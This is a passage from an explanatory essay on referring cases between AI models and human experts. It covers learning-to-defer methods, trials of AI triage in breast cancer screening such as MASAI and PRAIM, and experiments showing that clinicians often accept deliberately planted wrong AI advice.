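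### Learning to defer

So far we have assumed that the expert has the same miss rate and false alarm rate for all cases. Real experts are better at some cases than at others, and a system that predicted which ones could better choose what to refer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed training a model to do this and called the method learning to defer.

Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rule based on confidence would refer these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide them despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is particularly good, the model should refer cases more readily than its confidence alone would suggest.

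Madras and colleagues train a system to learn both what to predict and when to refer by minimising its total loss (loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was). Each training case adds the model's loss if the model decides, or the expert's loss if the system refers. The older approach adds a fixed penalty for every referral, which they show is the special case where the expert is equally good at everything. They tested the method with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, because real data on people's decisions was hard to get.

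Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, analysed the version that simply counts errors. Let *r* be 1 if the system refers a case and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is the average over all cases of

(1 − *r*) × [model is wrong] + *r* × [expert is wrong],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If all errors count equally and referral is free, the optimal rule is to refer a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it.

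Suppose a system can refer only one of two patients to a doctor. For patient A, the model is 70% confident in its answer and the doctor would be right 60% of the time. For patient B, the model is 90% confident and the doctor would be right 97% of the time. A rule based only on the model's confidence would refer A, for an average of 1.50 correct decisions out of two. The optimal rule refers B instead, which raises the average to 1.67.

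To apply this rule, the system must estimate how likely the expert is to be right about a patient she hasn't seen. The training data must therefore contain her past answers as well as the correct ones. She may also have information that the model lacks, such as what the patient told her. The system then has to predict, from the image alone, whether that information will help.

Training a network directly on the count of errors doesn't work well. Developers train a network by changing its weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The count jumps when a decision flips, but a small step usually flips none, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that changes a little with every step.

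Mozannar and Sontag built their surrogate loss by treating "refer" as one more possible answer. If a scan can be healthy or diseased, the network divides its probability among "healthy", "diseased" and "refer". The loss falls when the network puts more probability on the correct diagnosis. If the expert got that training case right, the loss also falls when the network puts more probability on "refer". Once trained, the system chooses the answer with the highest probability.

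For patient A, the ideal network would put about 0.44 on its preferred diagnosis, 0.19 on the other and 0.38 on "refer", so it would decide the case itself. For patient B, it would put 0.46, 0.05 and 0.49 on the same options, so it would refer. These numbers are the chances of being right (0.90, 0.10 and 0.97 for B) scaled down to add up to 1, which leaves their order unchanged. This surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the optimal decisions.

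A developer could instead train one model to diagnose and another to predict the expert's accuracy, then compare their outputs. This also gives the optimal referral rule if both models are flexible enough, but Mozannar and Sontag construct a case where it fails. The patients fall into two groups, and the expert always diagnoses the larger group correctly. A simple classifier trained on all the patients does badly on both groups because it has to fit both at once. If it is trained together with the referral rule, the larger group can be referred to the expert and the classifier only has to fit the smaller one.

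Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it assumes that the network could represent any function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that training with the early surrogates, including Mozannar and Sontag's, does not guarantee finding an error-free combination of model and referral rule, even when the network can represent one. For referral to several experts, they give surrogates that provide this guarantee under mild conditions.

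Referral is also limited, however well the system is trained, because it chooses between the model and the expert and doesn't combine what they know. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four equally likely answers, in which the model has one clue and the expert has another. Each clue narrows the answer down to two, so each of them is right half the time, and no way of choosing between them can do better. The two clues together always identify the answer. Pugnana and colleagues propose asking the expert for her clue and giving it to a second model, which then predicts the answer. This would be more accurate, but the expert would only supply evidence and a machine would make the decision. An organisation that refers cases so that a person will answer for the decisions would need another way to make someone accountable.

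### Several experts, and experts who change

In principle, the rule extends easily to settings with several experts, such as a radiology department. The system finds the expert most likely to be right about the case and refers the case if that expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

Training such a system is harder. The obvious method adds one "refer" answer for each expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a case four experts get right then affects the network during training five times as strongly as a case no expert gets right, so adding similar experts can make the model itself worse. An earlier fix counts only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right, but it lowers the scores of the others, so a specialist who is outstanding on one rare tumour may never receive a case.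 The paper's alternative estimates each expert's accuracy separately from the diagnosis, and in simulations it continued to refer cases to such specialists.

Under the basic rule, the system could send every hard case to the best radiologist, who would then have no time to read them properly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that treats each expert's accuracy as depending on how much work she has already done, and refers cases within a fixed limit.

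Hospitals also rarely have each doctor's independent answer on thousands of old cases. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a network to predict from a small sample when an expert will be right, and use its predictions to fill in the missing answers. With 100 labelled examples per expert, referral raised accuracy on a standard set of small photographs from 76.3% for the model alone to about 89%.

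That result should be read with care because the experts were simulated, each perfect on eight of the ten kinds of object and always wrong on the other two. The researchers also deliberately chose a weak model, since a modern one would have been nearly perfect and left little to refer. When they simulated experts who knew only two kinds of object, referral made the system up to 12.3 percentage points worse than the model alone, depending on the method. An ideal rule would have stopped referring cases, but a learned rule can misjudge how good the expert is.

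An expert's accuracy also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, which means false alarms rose from 17 to 28 per 100 healthy women. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were correct and refers fewer cases to her when her accuracy drops. It beat standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were again simulated.

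This method would be difficult to use in breast screening because it needs quick feedback on whether the expert was right. A missed cancer may not surface for two years, which is too late for the system to adjust to an expert who was tired when reading the scan. The researchers tested missing feedback and feedback that arrived a few cases late, but a delay of years is very different.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets both the available experts and their accuracy change, and assumes that the system finds out only whether the decision it used was correct. If it refers a case, it never learns whether its own answer would have been right. To learn about the alternatives, it must sometimes choose at random. That may be acceptable in content moderation, but in a clinic it means handling some patients' cases in a way that the system currently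 estimates to be worse for them, and a hospital would have to justify that as it would justify a clinical trial.

An expert's accuracy also depends on the information she has. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and an extra piece of information together, each with its own fee. For example, an expert who is second best without the patient's earlier scans might be the best choice with them, if they reduce her errors enough to justify the fee for fetching them.

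### When referral changes the expert

Most of these methods assume that the expert's chance of being right depends on the case, and perhaps on the expert, but not on which other cases the system sends her. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in two steps in *Too Much of the Same*.

Researchers tested three referral methods on a set of chest X-rays in which only 3.21% of the training cases were positive for a collapsed lung. One method used the model's confidence alone, one compared it with the expert's predicted accuracy, and one trained the model and the referral rule together. At 90% coverage, when the system refers about a tenth of all cases, the three methods referred between 38% and 48% of the positive cases.

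This isn't necessarily a fault, since rare conditions are harder to learn and a good rule should refer hard cases. If the test cases had the same mix as the training cases, 1,000 of them would include 32 positives, and the 100 referred to the expert would include about 12 to 16. Most of the referred cases would therefore still be negative, though a smaller share than in the full set. In other datasets, the researchers made one class rarer in training and retrained the models. With galaxy photographs, this raised that class's share of the referred cases from about half to about 90% under two of the methods.

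In the second step, the researchers tested how people cope with such a pile. They recruited 300 people online and kept 226 after excluding those who had repeatedly left the browser tab. Each participant classified 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. For some participants the two kinds were evenly split, for others 90% were smooth, and for the rest 90% were not smooth. Nobody told them the proportions or whether their answers were correct.

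People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common and better on whichever was rare. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time when the mix was even, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group but only 65% and 66% in the two uneven groups, because the common kind made up nine tenths of the galaxies there. The statistical analysis found no overall effect of the mix once it took the kind of galaxy into account.

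Earlier research on visual search would suggest the opposite. Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare targets, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants behaved more like students on a multiple-choice test who have answered "A" six times in a row and start to doubt the seventh. After a long run of identical answers, participants in the lopsided groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched. The researchers describe this explanation as exploratory.

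The participants were laypeople who had just learned what a smooth galaxy was, and a mistake cost them at most a £5 bonus. A radiologist has years of practice and knows that most mammograms are normal, so she has less reason to expect an even split between normal and abnormal cases. The study therefore doesn't show how much her accuracy would change or in which direction, and the prevalence effect suggests that it could change in the opposite direction from the participants'.

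It does make it hard to justify treating expert skill as independent of routing by default. If accuracy depends on the mix of cases, the figures a developer collected on unsorted cases stop being correct once the system starts sorting them. A change in the expert's error rate also changes the referral rule. In the earlier cost example, if the expert's miss rate rose from 10% to 20% because of the cases she received, the upper limit for referral would fall from about 0.25 to 0.15. The system would then send her fewer likely positives, which would change the mix again.

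Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the cases may be unevenly distributed, or designing the referral method to account for the effect. A warning is easy to add, but they haven't tested whether it helps. Regardless, a hospital should measure how well its radiologists perform on the cases the system sends them, and measure again whenever it changes the threshold.

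## What has AI triage done in breast cancer screening?

Researchers have tested most of the referral methods above only on simulated experts. However, radiologists in Sweden and Germany have used AI triage in screening hundreds of thousands of women for breast cancer, and the results show how it affected cancer detection, false alarms and working time.

### Two readers and a conference

Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany they work independently, and a consensus conference decides on any examination either finds suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues report that in PRAIM, a study of 12 German screening sites, radiologists discussed about 118 of every 1,000 women at a conference, recalled 42, took biopsies from 10 and found cancer in 6. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's verdict, and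 either can ask for a consensus meeting on a difficult case.

The second reading of a mammogram adds little for the work it takes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. On that estimate, finding one more cancer takes about 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists, so the second reading is the obvious place to reduce their workload.

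### Decision referral

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed decision referral, a way to divide the work between AI and radiologists. The AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and the programme sets two thresholds. The AI confidently classifies an examination as normal if it scores below the lower threshold and as suspicious if it scores above the upper one. Everything in between goes to a radiologist. The researchers chose the thresholds by testing pairs on past cases and keeping those that gave good results, whereas Chow's rule derives thresholds from the costs of errors.

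They then simulated the arrangement on old mammograms from two German screening sites whose images had not been used to develop the AI. Sensitivity here means the share of the cancers found by double reading.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
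| Decision referral, more cleared and fewer alerts | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, fewer cleared and more alerts | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone did worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the main setting did better on both. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists on examinations with very high or very low scores, and it left the rest to them. The last two rows use the same AI with different thresholds. One setting clears almost three quarters of examinations but finds no more cancers than a single radiologist. The other finds many more cancers but also raises more false alarms than a radiologist would.

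The simulation assumed that the radiologist would accept every confident verdict from the AI, right or wrong. Real radiologists might catch some of its mistakes, but they might also dismiss correct warnings. The data also contained only cancers that double reading had found, so the study could not measure whether the AI would spot cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara, the Berlin company that develops the software, funded the study and employed some of its authors.

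A year later, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) described a related system called CoDoC in *Nature Medicine*. It learns from past cases whether to trust the AI or the clinicians at each AI score. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. This analysis was also retrospective, and it is now mostly of historical interest because larger studies have since used AI triage in working clinics.

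### MASAI: one reader or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, only examinations that the Transpara software scored at 10 had a second reader. All readers could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then looked at the software's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Sixteen radiologists read the examinations, and they rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group.

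Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,033 women. The scores in the AI group sorted the cancers very sharply:

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

More than half of all the cancers were among just 490 examinations that the software had marked as extra high risk.

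Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44%. Nearly all of this reduction follows from the routing rule. Only 7% of the examinations scored 10, so the rule requires about 1.07 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of roughly 46% before counting consensus meetings. The researchers didn't measure time, but they estimated that at 50 examinations an hour the difference would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

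The most important question was whether the single reader would miss cancers that surfaced later. The final analysis covered two years of follow-up for nearly all of the 105,934 women randomised. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The trial was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given how much reading the AI might save. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside that limit, so the trial succeeded.

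The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The results are about as consistent with a fall of a third as with a modest rise. The 12% reduction comes from 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and chance alone would often produce a gap of that size (*p* = 0.41). Coverage of the trial tends to omit this uncertainty. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant. Gommers was more careful, and told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

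The evidence that AI improves detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity did not differ. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

Sensitivity clearly improved even though interval cancers did not clearly fall. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it also rises when screening finds more cancers. With AI it was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. With the control group's rate of interval cancers, it would still have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. So about two thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening.

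Whether the extra detections help the women depends on which cancers they were. Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet the totals, including interval cancers, were about 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without. Some of the difference may be chance. Some of the extra cancers would have surfaced later, and finding them early could help. Others might never have caused any harm, and diagnosing those, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. The worry is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 60 of these with AI and 38 without. However, Lund University describes most of the additional cancers in the trial as small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. If the AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, radiologists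 should find fewer cancers in these women at their next screening.

The trial also can't separate the effects of its parts, because the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1%. Lång and colleagues showed readers the scores on purpose, to make use of the AI's influence. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. Other designs try to limit this influence because wrong advice can also mislead. False positives did not rise, but the researchers warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the software as they get used to it.

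According to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026), MASAI is the only randomised trial of AI in screen reading to have reported so far. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all of the trial's images, which came from one model of mammography machine. Only the 15 with more than two years of experience in breast imaging could read alone. Single readers in a programme with less experienced staff might not do as well. Larger trials are under way in Norway, with 150,000 women, and the United States, with 400,000.

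### PRAIM: tags and alerts

PRAIM tested Vara's decision referral in ordinary German screening, but the AI no longer made any decisions. Its two thresholds now only determined which examinations were tagged "normal" and which could trigger the "safety net" alert. Eisemann and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women, who were counted in the AI group if at least one of their two readers used the AI-supported software and in the control group if neither did.

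After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates did not clearly differ, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. As in MASAI, many of the extra cancers were in situ, about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant on its own.

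The AI rated 3,959 examinations highly suspicious. In many of those cases the radiologist had already seen something, so the safety net showed only 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, just under half, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses made up about 12% of all cancers in the AI group, or one for every 11 alerts shown.

Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because each alert responded to one radiologist's verdict, and the second reader might have caught some of the cancers. But there were so many diagnoses that the alerts were probably responsible for a large share of them.

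Each of the 1,156 rejected alerts was either a false alarm or a cancer that the radiologist missed twice. Nobody can tell which until the women have had two or three years of follow-up.

Radiologists sent 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal to a consensus conference anyway. They recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers that the AI had missed. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three for the safety net.

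### Radiologists who could choose

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI software or their usual program, and they could see the normal tag before they chose. Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI software, which could queue them for quick reading, and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They switched because annotations from the two programs did not display well together at a conference, and because the AI software lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once for part of the study.

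This made the groups unequal. The AI had tagged 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, but only 53.3% in the control group, so the control group had a higher share of suspicious examinations. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan and reweight the data to compare examinations with the same tag and the same pair of readers, which widened the gap to the published 6.7 against 5.7. When they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the apparent benefit almost vanished, as expected.

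Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of evidence from PRAIM and similar studies as very low, partly because radiologists who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. This objection seems less serious for PRAIM, since nearly all of its 119 radiologists read examinations for both groups. A bigger problem is that radiologists chose which program to use for each examination. The adjustment can correct for that choice only as far as the tag and the readers explain it. If radiologists also switched to their usual program when an image looked worrying for some other reason, even more cancers would have ended up in the control group, and the study would understate the AI's benefit. Other habits could make it overstate the benefit. MASAI avoided this problem because a computer assigned each examination to a group at random, so its higher detection rate deserves more weight.

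Vara's part in PRAIM is another reason for some caution. Vara is listed among the authors' affiliations, and two of the authors, Stefan Bunk and Christian Leibig, also worked on the 2022 simulation. During the study, the company monitored the AI's output and updated the software ten times, including three changes to the AI models. Vara (2026) describes PRAIM on its website as a joint study with the University of Lübeck. None of this makes the results wrong, and the researchers have published their data and code, so outsiders can check the adjustment. Swedish cancer charities and public funds paid for MASAI, and the funders had no role in its design or analysis.

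### Images that no radiologist reads

In both studies, a radiologist read every examination. MASAI removed the second reader from most examinations, while PRAIM kept both readers. The AI's coverage, as defined earlier, was therefore zero. Neither study shows what happens when software clears an examination without a radiologist reading it, although both are often cited in support of doing that.

According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women. In MASAI's interim data, leaving mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have missed 6 of 244 cancers and cut the number of readings by about 80% compared with the control group. But the software analyses only the images, and about a quarter of recalls among women with scores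 of 1 to 9 were for symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. A programme that leaves images unread still needs someone to act on reported symptoms.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated this step with the PRAIM data. They assumed that every examination tagged normal went unread, which would remove 56.7% of the reading. The 20 cancers among the tagged examinations in the AI group would have gone undetected at that screening. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, because the safety net accounted for 204 cancers, far more than the 20 missed. The recall rate would have fallen to 32.6 per 1,000, 15% below the control group's.

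Partial automation looks better in the simulation than double reading without AI on both measures. The simulation can't include tumours that both the AI and the radiologists missed, because PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as they did before. Removing the easy examinations from their worklists might change their accuracy, as the galaxy experiment suggests.

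Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a prospective study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, which included 31,301 women. The AI system Transpara cleared the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The reading workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer detected. Detection and recall rose with conventional mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

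These results are encouraging, but a higher detection rate doesn't show that clearing women by software is safe. The radiologists had AI support for the images they read, and the extra cancers they found could mask a few that the software missed. Only a count of interval cancers among the cleared women would reveal those misses.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI system all read the same women's images, and any of the three could send a case to a consensus conference. This let the researchers compare combinations of readers without leaving any woman's images unread. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the study's margin for non-inferiority. Even in the AI-alone comparison, radiologists made the final decision at the consensus conference.

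### What the threshold decides

Published savings in reading work range from about a third to about two thirds. Ciurescu and colleagues declined to average them because each programme determines its saving when it picks the triage threshold. They call the saving "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". If MASAI had sent scores of 9 as well as 10 to two readers, the same software would have saved less.

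*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, which modelled two triage workflows with different thresholds. The first reduced the reading workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine double reading had found. The second reduced it by 37%, missed none, and lowered recalls by 12.2%, about twice as much as the first. In the live part of the study, the AI gave an additional reading after the radiologists, which found more cancers but increased the workload by 6%.

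Sossavi and colleagues found that triage left cancer detection almost unchanged across studies, with a ratio of 1.02, and that the studies agreed closely. Each study had set its threshold to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity, so the agreement shows only that programmes can reach that target when they tune the threshold to it. A hospital that copies the threshold without tuning it may not reach the target.

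Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British programme in which the vendor's recommended threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Staff recalibrated the threshold on local data and brought the rate down to 13.0%. A software upgrade to the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate, although the AI had not changed. Whoever is accountable for the threshold therefore has to keep checking it.

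Cutting the number of readings by a given percentage saves a smaller percentage of radiologists' working time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) found in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that reading screening mammograms takes up only about 9% of radiologists' working time across all 16 breast centres in Norway. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore free about 4.5% of their time. The rest of their work includes recalled women, consensus meetings and patients with symptoms.

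An increase in recalls can cancel out the time saved on reading. Hovda and colleagues assumed that a reading takes a radiologist one minute and a recall takes an hour. On those figures, if Norway's recall rate rose from 3.2% to just under 5%, the additional recalls would use up all the time saved by halving the number of readings.

Their figures also allow a rough comparison between MASAI and the Córdoba study. For every 1,000 women, MASAI saved about 920 readings, or 15 hours, and added about one hour of recalls. The Córdoba strategy saved about 1,270 readings, or 21 hours, but added seven hours of recalls. The net saving was about 14 hours in both. This estimate leaves out consensus meetings and assumes that every reading takes the same time, although low-risk images are quicker to read. Still, it suggests that a programme could leave most of its images unread by radiologists and save hardly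 any more of their time than MASAI, where a radiologist looked at every image.

A programme could use the time it saves to help women for whom mammography works poorly. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the randomised ScreenTrustMRI trial, which used an AI score to select the 6.9% of women at highest risk among those whose mammograms had looked normal, and referred them for an MRI scan. According to Ciurescu and colleagues, this found roughly four times as many cancers per 1,000 scans as choosing women by breast density.

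## Do experts catch the AI's errors, and what helps them?

The radiologists in PRAIM found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged normal, so experts catch some of an AI's errors. Missed cancers may stay hidden for years, which makes it hard to measure in screening studies what share of errors they catch. Researchers can measure this in experiments, because they know the right answers in advance and can choose where the AI goes wrong.

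### A program that kept getting worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 people listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and label each one normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

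The researchers edited the AI's answers by hand so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The instructions, however, said that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation tests. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken.

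Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened first and committed to an answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people notice and override the AI's mistakes.

With the AI's help, participants labelled 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block of ten and 58% in the last. The group that listened first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the recordings had not become harder. Those participants did worse because they changed correct answers to match the AI.

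Committing to an answer first did not protect them. The two groups did about equally well overall. In the last block, the group that answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer immediately. That gap doesn't show that answering first is harmful, because with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the gap.

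Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

The AI's last ten answers were all wrong, so participants had to override it to answer correctly. They overrode it more than half the time, yet most didn't report that it had got worse. They seem to have considered each disagreement separately instead of counting them up.

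The experiment was small and artificial. A real diagnostic program is unlikely to fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. Everyone also saw the decline in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later blocks, and nobody can tell how much of the final drop came from the mismatched pictures. Participants had only a recording and a few facts about the patient, whereas a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient. But participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and many clinics allow less time than that. Adjusting for experience didn't change the results, but a study with 11 experienced doctors could only have detected a large difference.

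### Two definitions of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. The human and the AI together must do better than the AI alone under the first, and no worse than the human alone under the second.

The participants failed the first test while the AI was working well, getting 81% right when the AI got 90%. They passed it in the other three blocks, although in the last one the AI was wrong every time. They failed the second test in those same three blocks, because they would have done better without the AI.

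If a hospital keeps an expert as a safeguard against malfunctions, the second definition matters more, because the expert has to perform well when the system fails. The first matters more if the expert is there to improve on a system that already works.

Neither definition simply counts the errors the expert catches, which is sensible because a doctor could catch every error by rejecting every answer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this opposite failing, the rejection of an algorithm's output, algorithmic aversion. The clinicians at Penda Health may have shown it, since they often ignored alerts that an expert panel had judged sound.

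### Wrong marks and missing marks

Most of the people who judged the heart sounds were beginners. Experienced specialists resist wrong advice better, but it still often misleads them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

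| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, rather than with no suggestion. The right suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated and made far more errors than products in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

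Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. The most experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without the AI. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the contrast with Dratsch's veterans may be partly due to chance.

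An AI can also mislead an expert by failing to mark a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. These readers first read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same ones six weeks later with marks from a commercial program. On the 14 cancers that the program failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

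The program also marked 14 cases wrongly, and the readers improved on those, with median specificity rising from 21% to 39%. These were difficult images that often looked suspicious to the readers anyway. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wanted to recall when they read it unaided. The program put three marks on it with low suspicion scores, two of 35% and one of 10%. Only two readers wanted a recall after seeing those marks, so a low score beside a mark may reassure readers.

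A radiologist can check an AI's mark by looking at that spot, but when the AI leaves no mark, she has no particular spot to check. PRAIM's safety net avoided this problem by appearing only after the radiologist had decided, but the tags PRAIM put on exams the AI judged normal were visible from the start.

AI may still help radiologists overall. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced another eye-tracking study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and helped them give more attention to suspicious areas. Taib and colleagues deliberately made the program wrong in nearly half of their cases. If the same drop in sensitivity applied to software that misses 11 of every 100 cancers, readers would miss three or four more of those 11, but a gain of only four percentage points on the other 89 would make up for it.

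### Checking a language model

Researchers know less about how well doctors check language models. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a model. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, even though every physician had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Since they had all taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly didn't fully protect physicians from the model's errors.

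Sánchez suggests a reason this kind of output may be harder to check. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot, but checking a diagnosis that a language model gives in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an expert who saves a lot of time by reviewing a model's diagnoses instead of diagnosing from scratch is probably not checking them.

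### Why errors get through

"Automation bias" means accepting wrong advice from a machine, whatever the reason. It can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

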